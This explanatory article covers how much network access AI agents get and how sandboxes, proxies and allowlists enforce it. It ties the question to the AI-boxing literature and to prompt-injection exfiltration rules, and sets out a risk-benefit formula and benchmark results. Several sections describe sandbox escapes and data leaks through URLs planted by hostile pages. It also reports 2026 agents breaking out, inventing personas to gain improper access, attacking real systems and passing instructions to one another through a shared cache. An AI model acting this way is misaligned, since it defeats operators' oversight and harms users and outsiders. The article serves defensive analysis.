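# Internet and live data access for AI systems: the trade-off between safety and capability

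## Levels of access: from a local filesystem to the live web

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or opening web pages. On a machine with no network connection, an agent has only the files that somebody put there. With an internet connection, it can install software, look up a paper published this morning and query a database that changes daily. It can also read instructions that a stranger planted for it, send private data out, or disturb other people's computers. Whoever runs an agent usually has to trade capability against safety when deciding how much access to grant, because most connections that make an agent more useful also create more opportunities for errors and attacks.

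There are several arrangements between no connection and a full one. An operator can supply a stored copy of the web, allow only a handful of addresses, or allow reading while blocking uploads. These arrangements differ in what information can enter and leave the system, so a claim about "internet access" means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

### Learning from the web and reading it at work

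A language model can draw on the web during training and again while it does a task. In training, a developer runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates, and trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text, code and scientific material. After training, the weights hold only a compressed and imperfect trace of those pages.

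A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the knowledge in them stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a reference page from the AI developer Anthropic for its model of that name, defines the cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". It gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the model, which was released on 1 September. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer release does not always have a later one.

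The cutoff is also less sharp than a date suggests, because a fact can be in a model's weights and still not appear in its answers. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models for knowledge of the change and found it in at least 20. When asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%. Presumably the training text contains far more pages with the old provinces than with the new ones.

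When an agent reads at work, the text of a page or file enters its context, the working input it holds for one task. The weights do not change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this in a formula. For a question q and a collection of documents D, the probability of an answer a is

P(a | q, D) = Σ_d P(a | q, d) · P(d | q, D)

where the second factor is the chance that the search returns document d, and the first is the chance that the model gives answer a with d in front of it. An answer can go wrong in either factor, because the search returns a poor document or because the model misuses a good one. Phan and Nguyen saw something like the latter when they supplied an old and a new passage together. Small models that had not learned of the reform in training gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, against 0–5% for five models that had, though those five also differed in size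 or provider.

Access levels control only what a model reads while it is working. A model disconnected from the internet still keeps what it learned in training. Harmful content can reach a model at either stage. Attackers can plant documents in its training data, which is called data poisoning. In prompt injection, content that an agent reads while working contains instructions, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them.

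### How a sandbox enforces its limits

Operators usually set the access level by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks those commands can reach. The model can run outside the sandbox. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the controlling software sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

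Inside a sandbox, the operating system gives each command its own filesystem. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a command shell for agents, puts only permitted directories in that filesystem. It also removes the direct network connection, so requests can leave only through a proxy, a program that forwards or refuses each one according to a set of rules. Where a direct connection still exists, a program could bypass the proxy, so the coding benchmark *Permission Denied* (2026) adds a firewall rule that rejects any traffic that does, including traffic from programs started by the agent's own programs. The rules have to be outside the sandbox because an agent may control everything inside it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents administrator rights inside their sandboxes and kept the network rules in the proxy and the surrounding cluster, where no command from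 inside a sandbox could change them.

An operator can separately limit which files an agent can read or damage and whom it can contact over the network, but each limit is weak without the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with free network access could send out the keys to a user's other machines, while one with free file access could escape the sandbox and obtain a connection. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a command can escape by writing to a startup or settings file that a later program reads, which widens the command's access on the next run. The documentation also notes that the sandbox applies to shell commands, while the built-in web tools follow other rules, so a list of permitted domains for commands does not restrict what the web tool fetches. UK AISI treats tools as a separate axis of isolation, alongside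 the host machine and the network.

Proxies also differ in how much of a request they examine. Some check only the domain, and an older version of Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's proxy this way. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy must decrypt a request to check its full address. Reflection's engineers installed their own certificate in the sandboxes to allow this, but according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, programs that accept only a particular certificate remain incompatible. Zarov and colleagues wrote rules for individual hosts, paths and types of request, and could change them partway through a task. For example, the setup phase could have broad access, with a narrower policy taking effect before the agent's first command.

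### One protein analysis at six levels

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to analyse a set of protein structures. The agent needs a software library that reads structure files, a recent paper on the proteins, and a reference file of annotations or predicted structures. It also needs this week's new entries from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. In the table, each level adds to the one before. This is a simplification, because an operator may well supply a snapshot without packages.

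| Access level | Software library | Recent paper | Reference file | This week's PDB entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local files only | Only if already on disk | Only if already on disk | Yes, as old as the stored copy | No |
| Package mirror | Yes | Only if already on disk | Yes, as old as the stored copy | No |
| Snapshot | Yes | Only if older than the snapshot | Yes, as of the snapshot's date | No |
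| Allowlist | Yes | Only if the publisher is on the list | Current, if its source is on the list | Only if the archive is on the list |
| Open reading | Yes | Yes, unless behind a paywall | Current | Yes |
| Reading and writing | Yes | Yes, including through a login | Current | Yes |

With local files only, the agent can run code and can read and write in its own directories. Nothing comes in after the task starts, and nothing leaves until a person collects the results, but a file already on the disk can carry hidden instructions. If nobody installed the library the analysis needs, the analysis stops at once. An installed library can also fail later, as formats change. wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026), from the consortium that runs the archive, warns that entries with its planned longer identifiers, expected around mid-2027, are incompatible with the old PDB file format. An outdated reference file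 is harder to notice because it still opens normally and gives the agent no sign that the database has changed. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, version 6 of that collection of AI-predicted structures dropped 39.3 million of the 214.7 million in version 4, about 18%, and added 65.7 million others.

A package mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages so that agents need not contact public registries. It fixes only the step of installing libraries. The packages it delivers bring in any bugs or malicious code they contain. Requests send package names to the operator's server and sometimes further, since some traffic from Reflection's sandboxes still reaches external services despite mirrors and caching. Packages can also contain the solution to an agent's task. Zarov and colleagues found that a public server for Go packages would supply later versions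 of the project an agent was supposed to repair, with the repair already made, and they had to write rules to block those addresses.

A snapshot is a stored copy of web pages or data from a fixed date. The agent can search and read widely in it, and if the search runs on the operator's own servers, no outside party receives the queries. The snapshot may contain hostile pages, but the operator can inspect them beforehand, and every run gets the same text. The PDB issues such copies every year. *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026), from RCSB PDB, the consortium's American partner, reports 246,905 structures in the copy of 1 January 2026.

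A local copy of the Protein Data Bank made in January lacks this week's entries and any paper published since. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026) reports that 4,286 structures were released in the first quarter, about 330 a week. At that pace, the January copy would lack about 16,000 structures by early December. Entries and their papers tend to be missing together, because depositors asked for 84.6% of the quarter's new deposits to be held until publication.

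How much the gap matters depends on the question. Structures released in 2025 made up 7.1% of the year-end total, according to the previous year's edition of RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. A year-old copy might be adequate for calculating an average over the whole archive, but it would be useless for a question about one of the missing structures. Counting new entries also understates how outdated a copy is, because old entries change. UniProt (2026) reports that the 4 November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, added 332 sequences but revised the annotations of 506,048 of its 576,073 entries. That count includes both trivial and important revisions.

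An allowlist names the only addresses an agent may contact. It gives the agent live access to them, meaning a connection to the current version of each website or database. If the PDB is on the list, the agent can get this week's entries. General-purpose lists tend to suit programmers. The preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, contains package registries and code-hosting sites but no protein archive. The 205 domains in *Permission Denied* are also a list for developers, with no additions for particular tasks. Access to the paper an agent needs is harder to provide, because papers are spread across many publishers' sites and nobody knows in advance which one the agent will need.

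Even a short allowlist can permit broad access. On a code-hosting site, for example, an AI system can read text and programs posted by anyone with an account, and with an account of its own it can also upload data. A link on a permitted site may also redirect to a different site, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes, so checking only the first address is not enough.

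Open reading removes the list. The agent can fetch any public page, so every step of the analysis succeeds unless the paper is behind a paywall, but any published text can also come in. Reading sends information out too, because a program must request each page from the server that holds it. The request contains the page's full address, which servers commonly log, and an address can carry data, such as the terms of a search. An agent that looks up an unpublished protein sequence in a public search engine has disclosed the sequence, even with no attacker involved. An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately. OpenAI describes a hostile page that induces an agent to request an address with the user's private data appended, which the attacker then reads in the server's log. Read-only access is therefore an outbound channel, a route by which information can leave the sandbox, and it is enough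 for exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of private data.

Blocking uploads does not stop an agent from leaking data through the web addresses it requests. In HTTP, the web's protocol, a GET request asks for a page and a POST request submits data. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict an agent to GET and two related methods, which stops it from posting a file to a server, but the agent can still put data in the address of a GET request. For ChatGPT, OpenAI checks the address itself. The agent loads a page automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address on the public web. An address made up to hold someone's data should therefore fail the check. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in another product, since fixed, that let an agent reveal personal details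 just by choosing which links to open.

With both read and write access, an agent can also submit forms, upload files, publish code and act through a user's accounts. It can therefore read pages behind a login and change other people's systems. The protein analysis needs none of this unless the researcher also wants the agent to deposit its results in a public archive, or a search service accepts long sequences only by POST. A rule against writing would block that POST request even though the agent is only looking something up. Write access can also be narrowly limited. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub outside the sandbox. A proxy checks that the agent is sending code only to the branch (a separate line of a project's code) configured for the session, and only then attaches the credentials and forwards the request.

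## Arguments for confining an AI system, and their limits

People were trying to stop programs from leaking information decades before anyone built an AI agent. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Lampson defined a confined program as one that, while it runs, cannot pass information to any program except its caller. A company that rents a payroll program, for example, wants to get the results back without its salary data going anywhere else.

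A program that is forbidden to write files for its owner can still leak a customer's data to the owner. The program has to report its charges so that the owner can bill the customer, and it could hide data in those figures. It could also send a message by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could detect. Lampson called the load a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. An agent's web request resembles the bill, because the agent has to send it to get a page and it can carry extra data.

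Lampson considered total isolation, in which a program calls no other program, but found it impractical. He proposed a looser rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined.

Writers on advanced AI took up the idea under the name "boxing". Lampson wanted to protect the caller, so information could flow to the caller freely, but that flow also becomes a danger if the program may be cleverer than the people using it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and ways of controlling it, such as isolating it physically and resetting it between questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

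In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed boxing as capability control, which limits what a system can do, as opposed to methods that shape its goals. He thought capability control could only be a temporary and auxiliary measure. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had a narrower purpose in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They wanted a container in which developers could test a system before knowing its abilities or goals, since the testing itself might be unsafe. Of these proposals, theirs is the closest to how AI developers use sandboxes today.

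The argument that these texts share has three premises:

1. A system can harm the outside world only through some channel.
2. Fewer channels mean fewer harms.
3. A useful system must have at least one channel, because otherwise nobody would ever see its results.

The premise that harm needs a channel is close to true by definition, provided that "channel" includes the answers people read. Fewer channels mean less risk only if other things stay equal. One wide channel can carry more than five narrow ones, and a missing connection can itself cause harm, as when an agent relies on an outdated annotation file or never receives a security fix. A useful system needs at least one channel, so confinement can reduce its risk but not eliminate it.

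### Objections to boxing, and the replies

A confined AI system can still affect the outside world through people who read its answers and act on them. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set it free. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a confined AI in text conversations, and some of the volunteers acting as guards agreed to release him. He held only a handful of these conversations and did not publish them, so they show that persuasion can work on some people but provide little evidence of how often it would.

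Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that even machines with no network connection can sometimes be breached with a little human help, and that people are often the most vulnerable point. Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that in security tests UK AISI ran in 2026, agents invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. Those agents were dealing with outsiders, though, whereas the people guarding a confined AI know what they are guarding.

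The usual response to the risk that a confined AI system will persuade people to act on harmful advice is to narrow its output. A yes or no leaves less room for persuasion than a page of advice, and a program can check some results, such as a mathematical proof, before anyone acts on them. This works for tasks whose answers are short or easy to check. But a researcher who asks for an interpretation of a protein's structure needs paragraphs of free text, and restricting the text enough to remove the risk of persuasion would also remove most of the interpretation.

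Another objection is that a boxed model keeps what it learned in training. Disconnecting it therefore does little against a user who wants dangerous general knowledge, and nothing to correct errors it learned from the training data. Bostrom raised a stronger version of the objection, that a sufficiently capable system could infer a good deal about the outside world from very little data. The reply is that a confined model, however much it has learned, still cannot see this week's database entries, log in to an account or send a file to a stranger. The objection also supports confinement in one respect, because a model that learned a lot in training loses less by being offline.

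The objection that has gained the most force in 2026 is that isolation weakens as models become more capable. A sandbox is software, so it has flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report from the security firm Trail of Bits on a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model broke out of virtual machines (software imitations of a whole computer) often enough that the tester judged an off-the-shelf virtual machine "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent".

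Some security specialists attribute this year's failures to weak security practices. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe argues that basic, known practices such as better sandboxing would have stopped the incidents at AI developers. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), thinks that an openly available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with the right tools around it, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If Saxe and Ptacek are right, the incidents provide little evidence about how well-built sandboxes would perform. But Saxe limits his claim to the abilities of current models, or perhaps those of three months earlier, so it does not address concerns about later models.

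The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a stronger form of confinement called Guillotine, which James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali designed for models that may be actively hostile. It enforces the limits in hardware, cuts the machine off from all networks and adds fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. Getting better at finding bugs does not help a model cross a network connection that doesn't exist, so the people around the machine become the likelier weakness. However, such a system can have no live access of any kind.

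Confinement can also fail only partially. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that the OpenAI agents that reached the internet in 2026 did not take their own weights with them. The weights kept running on OpenAI's computers, so staff could have tracked down the machines as a last resort. Sourbut therefore distinguishes breaking out of a sandbox, which has happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

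How long one expects to be able to rely on confinement depends partly on what one thinks caused the loss-of-control incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that people working on AI safety have largely read them as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. Either reading favours better sandboxes now. But if the agents' goals are the main trouble, a better sandbox mostly gives developers more time to fix them, as Bostrom thought in 2014.

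The early papers focus more on whether an AI system can be confined than on whether its owner will keep it confined. If a confined system cannot do the job, its users may be tempted to replace it with an unconfined one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives a frank example of an owner loosening its restrictions. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 that level of access was routine, and Anthropic said that it had made its developers more productive.

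This objection is strong for products but weaker for tests, because a developer who confines a model for two weeks of testing can still release it with more access afterwards, although the delay sets the developer back in a race. The competitive pressure is also weaker for tasks an agent can finish from local files, where a less confined rival has little advantage. A rule that binds every competitor removes some of the disadvantage of being careful, which is one reason the security expert in Harvard's interview wants regulation that balances safety with speed of development.

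### What an attacker needs to steal data

The literature on AI boxing is mostly about what an AI might do of its own accord. For ordinary agents, a more immediate worry is that someone else will take control of them through prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026) treats isolation as a core defence against this, because it lets the operator decide who and what can talk to the agent.

In June 2025 Willison described a condition for one such attack, the theft of private data, and called it the "lethal trifecta". The agent must have access to private data, it must read content that an attacker could have written, and it must have some way to send information out. All three have to be present:

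theft by prompt injection requires D and U and O

where D stands for private data, U for untrusted content and O for an outbound channel. A conjunction fails if any one part is false, so an operator who can reliably remove one part does not need to detect the attack at all.

Suppose the protein researcher's directory contains unpublished sequences, and a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent to send them to an attacker's address. If the operator removes the sequences from the sandbox, the agent may follow the instructions but has nothing worth sending. If the agent reads only files that the lab wrote, it never sees the instructions. If the agent has no outbound channel, it may read the instructions and try to follow them, but it cannot send the sequences.

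Open reading meets two of the condition's three parts, since any page may be hostile and any request can carry data out in its address. An agent with open reading therefore meets the whole condition as soon as someone gives it access to a private file. A snapshot searched on the operator's own servers exposes the agent to untrusted content but gives it no way to send data out, so the researcher can keep the sequences in the sandbox. An allowlist falls in between, depending on whether strangers can post to the listed sites or collect data from them.

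An agent can still do useful work without access to private data. Anthropic's engineers, as quoted by Willison, point out that credentials that "never enter the sandbox" cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. Claude Code's GitHub proxy works this way, though an agent can still misuse an account without holding its key.

Meta turned the condition into a design rule in October 2025, under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

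- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check. The main difference from Willison's version is the phrase "change state", which covers deleting files, making purchases and altering records as well as sending data out.

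Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe, because an agent that reads hostile content and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Krebs on Security describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline in which the damage went well beyond stolen data. It began with a prompt injection and ended with a rogue copy of another agent, OpenClaw, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

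Several other harms fall outside both rules. A hostile page can feed an agent false data, which spoils the analysis even if nothing leaves the sandbox. An agent can also accidentally disclose information through a search, with no attacker involved. It can even cause harm while pursuing the task its operator set, as happened in the 2026 tests. In that case there is no injected instruction to block, and removing untrusted content would not help.

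A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, but a separate authorisation system has to control what the agent may do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym reservation agent whose permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. In a public archive with thousands of depositors, an authorisation system would allow an agent to edit only its own lab's entries.

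Meta's limit applies to a single session, so it can miss an attack that spans two. An agent might read hostile content in one session and save a note, and a second agent with private data and an outbound channel might read that note later. Neither session looks dangerous if the operator counts the note as trusted. To apply the limit properly, an operator has to track where stored text came from.

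Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, bases his argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* on a similar gap. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a cache of software packages. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that agents found they could leave each other instructions in the cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green describes himself in the essay as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

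From this, Green reasons about a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. A worm made of text would need a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the message on, and Green argues that both now exist. He sees the same conditions when personal assistants replace the test agents and email, Slack or shared documents replace the cache. He also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment team that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild.

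The shared cache broke Lampson's 1973 rule because every confined agent called it, and it was neither trustworthy nor confined. A separate cache for each run would probably have closed that route. The same fix doesn't work for email, because an assistant that cannot exchange messages with other people's assistants loses much of its purpose. Green shows that sandboxing each agent separately is not enough when the agents can write to one another. He does not estimate how likely a worm is, and filtering messages or limiting forwarding might slow one down considerably.

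### Weighing added benefit against added harm

None of these arguments settles how much access a particular agent should have. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two for each kind of harm, and comparing the sum with what the access is worth, gives a rule for moving from one access level to a higher one:

grant the access if ΔB > Σ_i Δp_i · L_i

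Here ΔB is the added benefit, Δp_i is the added probability of harm i, and L_i is the loss if that harm occurs. Σ denotes the sum of the products over all harms. Some Δp_i can be negative, since live access makes errors from outdated data less likely.

Take the protein analysis again, with a search service that accepts long sequences only by POST. The lab is considering full read and write access instead of a snapshot. All numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that live access saves two hours of work at $60 an hour, so ΔB is $120 per task, and that it adds three risks.

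| Harm | Added probability per task | Loss to the lab | Loss to everyone, lab included | Expected loss to the lab | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpublished sequence leaks | 1 in 2,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25 | $25 |
| A false page spoils the analysis | 1 in 200 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $10 | $10 |
| The agent damages another organisation's system | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $5 | $100 |
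| Sum | | | | $40 | $135 |

If the lab counts only its own losses, it expects to gain $120 and lose $40, so it grants the access. If it counts everyone's losses, the expected loss is $135, which exceeds the gain, so it should refuse. The decision changes only because outsiders bear 95% of the loss when the agent damages someone else's system.

The break-even probability is the value at which benefit and expected loss are equal. For damage to another organisation, one subtracts the other expected losses from the benefit and divides by the size of the loss:

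p* = ($120 − $35) / L

The break-even probability p* is 0.0017 (about 1 in 590) if the lab counts only its own $50,000 loss, and 0.000085 (about 1 in 11,800) if it counts the full $1,000,000. The lab would therefore accept 20 times as much risk to outsiders as it would if it had to pay for all the damage. Break-even figures are often more useful than a direct estimate, because judging whether a risk is above or below 1 in 590 is easier than estimating it exactly.

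The comparison also depends on which alternatives the lab considers. Suppose an allowlist with the Protein Data Bank and the search service provides $100 of the $120 benefit and cuts the three probabilities to 1 in 20,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The lab's expected loss falls to about $5, so its net gain is about $95, compared with $80 for full access. Although full access is better than a snapshot, it adds $20 of benefit and about $35 of expected loss compared with the allowlist. The lab should therefore prefer the allowlist even if it doesn't care about outsiders.

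Small probabilities add up over many tasks. If the chance of damaging somebody else's system is 1 in 10,000 per task, a company that runs 50,000 such tasks a year should expect about five cases. Real rates are hard to find. According to figures that Willison quotes, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six, about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude had compromised or attacked real systems. That rate does not apply to a protein analysis, because those tests instructed the model to carry out attacks and a setup mistake had left it online.

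The formula is least reliable when an attacker is involved or the possible loss is enormous. Attackers choose their targets, so the probability of a leak tends to rise with the value of the data, and a year without a leak is poor evidence that the next will be safe. When the possible loss is enormous, the break-even probability is too small to measure. If a harm would cost a trillion dollars and the benefit per task is $120, the break-even probability is about 1 in 8 billion. As a rule of thumb, n independent tasks without an incident show with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3/n, so confirming 1 in 8 billion would take about 25 billion tasks without an incident. For harms of that size, the case for confinement has to rest on how the system works, because no test record could be long enough.

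Anthropic expects the balance to move towards more access. Its engineers say that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with capability and access. They also say that the benefits lost by not deploying are now large enough to favour adoption if products can be made safe. Under the formula, this shift is possible but not guaranteed. If the probability of failure halves while the possible damage triples, the expected loss rises by half, and the user is better off only if the added benefit grows by more than that increase. Anthropic also sells these agents, and its statement concerns the benefits to those who deploy them.

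Outsiders can also gain from access. If the protein analysis leads to a published result that other labs use, some of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, and a full account has to include that in ΔB. But the organisations whose systems an agent damages are usually not the ones that gain, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. Making the lab, as operator, liable for all the damage would bring its calculation closer to one that counts everyone's gains and losses, at least up to the amount it could pay.

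## Experiments that compare models with and without web access

Whether extra access is worth its risks depends on ΔB, the benefit it adds. The $120 in the protein example was invented, but researchers can measure the benefit for a given kind of task by running the same models with and without a search tool and comparing the scores. In experiments from 2026, the difference ranged from nothing measurable on long engineering tasks to almost the entire score on questions about recent, obscure facts.

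Nearly all of these experiments let agents read the web but not write to it, and several used a snapshot or a filtered version. They therefore measure the value of looking things up, which is only part of what a live connection offers.

### Long engineering tasks

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested search on 26 engineering tasks that domain experts wrote for the company Mercor. An agent has 4 to 18 hours for each task, such as speeding up a database engine, designing an electric aircraft or locating the earthquakes in a sequence. A separate program scores the work on cases the agent never saw. A reward of 1 represents the estimated best performance possible with current technology.

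Five models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GLM-5.3, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol) attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without, for a total of 1,040 trials in each arm. With search, an agent could query and read a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026, using up to 50 searches and 100 page requests per run. Both arms had the same budgets and the same instructions, except for a short passage telling the agent whether it had web access.

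Offering search raised the mean reward by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018). Halving the working time on five of the tasks lowered the mean reward for Opus 5.5 and Sol by 0.091. No single task's difference between having and not having search remained significant after a correction for testing 26 tasks.

However, agents used the web tools in only 13% of the trials that offered them. In the other 87%, agents in both arms were working offline, so the result measures the effect of offering search and gives little information about the effect of using it. If the offer made no difference to agents that ignored it, a standard correction divides the effect of the offer by the share of trials that took it up:

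effect of using search = 0.003 / 0.13 ≈ 0.023

Dividing the ends of the interval in the same way gives a range from about −0.085 to 0.138, which includes a benefit larger than the loss from halving the working time.

Cole and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which they told Opus 5.5 and Sol to research prior work before writing any code. The agents searched in 79 of 80 trials across five tasks. Agents in the control trials got the same instruction but had no web access, so they could use only what the model knew and what was already on the machine. The difference in mean reward was 0.000, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.035. This is better evidence about the effect of using search, and it makes a large benefit on those five tasks unlikely, although a gain of 0.03 is still consistent with the result. The control trials ran two days after the search trials, so there is a small chance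 that other conditions also differed.

To see what agents did with the pages they found, the researchers reviewed 363 trials that had used the web, without knowing the model or score for each. These were the 135 from the main study, the 79 from the follow-up and 149 others. Retrieved content changed the final work in 110 trials (30%). It helped in 72 of these, was neutral in 3 and had an unclear effect in 35. It made the final work worse in none, but in three other trials agents worked for at least two hours on approaches they had found online and later abandoned.

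Agents mostly found methods that the models already knew. Of 180 retrieved ideas that reached the final work, 132 (73%) also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Search was more useful for small facts about the local setup. One Opus 5.5 agent had already planned a faster routine for a particular graphics processor but needed the exact syntax of an instruction. Nine minutes after looking it up, it had a faster version that passed the checks. Methods from other settings often did not fit. A Sol agent built a numerical shortcut from something it had read, found it was 2–20% slower on its hardware and dropped it.

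These counts do not measure cause and effect. A reviewer who judges that a retrieved idea helped may not know whether the agent would have scored lower without it. Some of the 48 ideas missing from the offline runs might have appeared with more offline runs.

Mercor accepted a task for the study only if adapting public work would still leave substantial engineering to do. Where suitable public tools existed, the task's authors ran them, and none scored above 0.259. Each task also came with documentation and with data, examples or tests. In ordinary engineering, somebody has often published a solution that needs only small changes, and finding it can save most of the work. The study deliberately excluded such cases, so it cannot show how much search helps with them.

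Agents in both arms also had to build with the tools already on the machine. They could read about a library but could not download packages, code, data or models. The study compares local files with a snapshot of readable pages. It does not test the package mirror or any access level above the snapshot, so it provides no evidence about what an engineer loses when an agent cannot install a library or fetch a dataset.

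### Academic questions, and the problem of "with tools"

AI developers often publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools. One such test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. R&D World (2026) collected HLE scores from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and from OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5. The last column below divides each model's gain from tools by the share of questions it missed without them.

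| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

The gain in points shrinks as models know more, but much of the decline occurs because stronger models get fewer questions wrong without tools. Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and roughly ties with it with them. This is consistent with knowledge from training partly replacing looking things up, although two models are not much evidence.

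Web access was also not the only difference between the two columns. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the test, Mythos Preview's tools included code execution as well as web search and page fetching. The model could also condense its context repeatedly and continue for up to 3 million tokens. A model that gets a physics question right by running a calculation did not need the internet to answer it. Separating the effect of code execution from that of web access would take a third run, with code but no web. Anthropic tested only the two configurations, so its figures do not show how many of the 7.9 points came from web access.

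### Obscure facts, old and new

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to require sustained browsing. The R&D World table gives scores of 84.3% to 88.0% for single agents with tools, but no scores without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) reports that six other models solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions with all tools removed. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

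Tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, which scored highest without them, and 49.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored lowest. Gains on HLE in the same study were much smaller, at 5.8 to 9.0 points for the three models whose figures the text gives. The tools included a Python interpreter, which probably matters less on BrowseComp than on HLE because finding an obscure name or date seldom requires a calculation.

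A model with broad general knowledge can guess plausible answers, so a high score without tools does not prove that it had memorised the questions and answers. With web access, it can search to confirm its guesses. To remove this shortcut, Fan and colleagues wrote LiveBrowseComp, a test of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it. They drew the facts from sources such as film, sports and earthquake databases and lists of software vulnerabilities, and left out widely reported events.

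Without search, all the models tested scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, so access raised each model's score by at least 26 points. The same models had scored 51% to 77% on BrowseComp with the same tools. People using web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new questions do not seem harder to research.

The score without search was near zero because reviewers removed any question that a person could answer from older pages. The improvement with search is more informative, though even the best model with search failed more than half of the questions. Still, many real tasks resemble this test, such as answering a question about a protein structure released this week.

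### Search results without the right page

Adding a search tool can make answers worse if the pages the agent needs are missing. Fan and colleagues tested this by letting agents search a fixed library of documents for BrowseComp questions, after removing every document that supported a correct answer. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or resembled the right document without containing the answer.

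All six models did worse with the depleted library than with no tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The agents apparently gave up correct guesses when they could not confirm them, or followed a near miss to a wrong answer.

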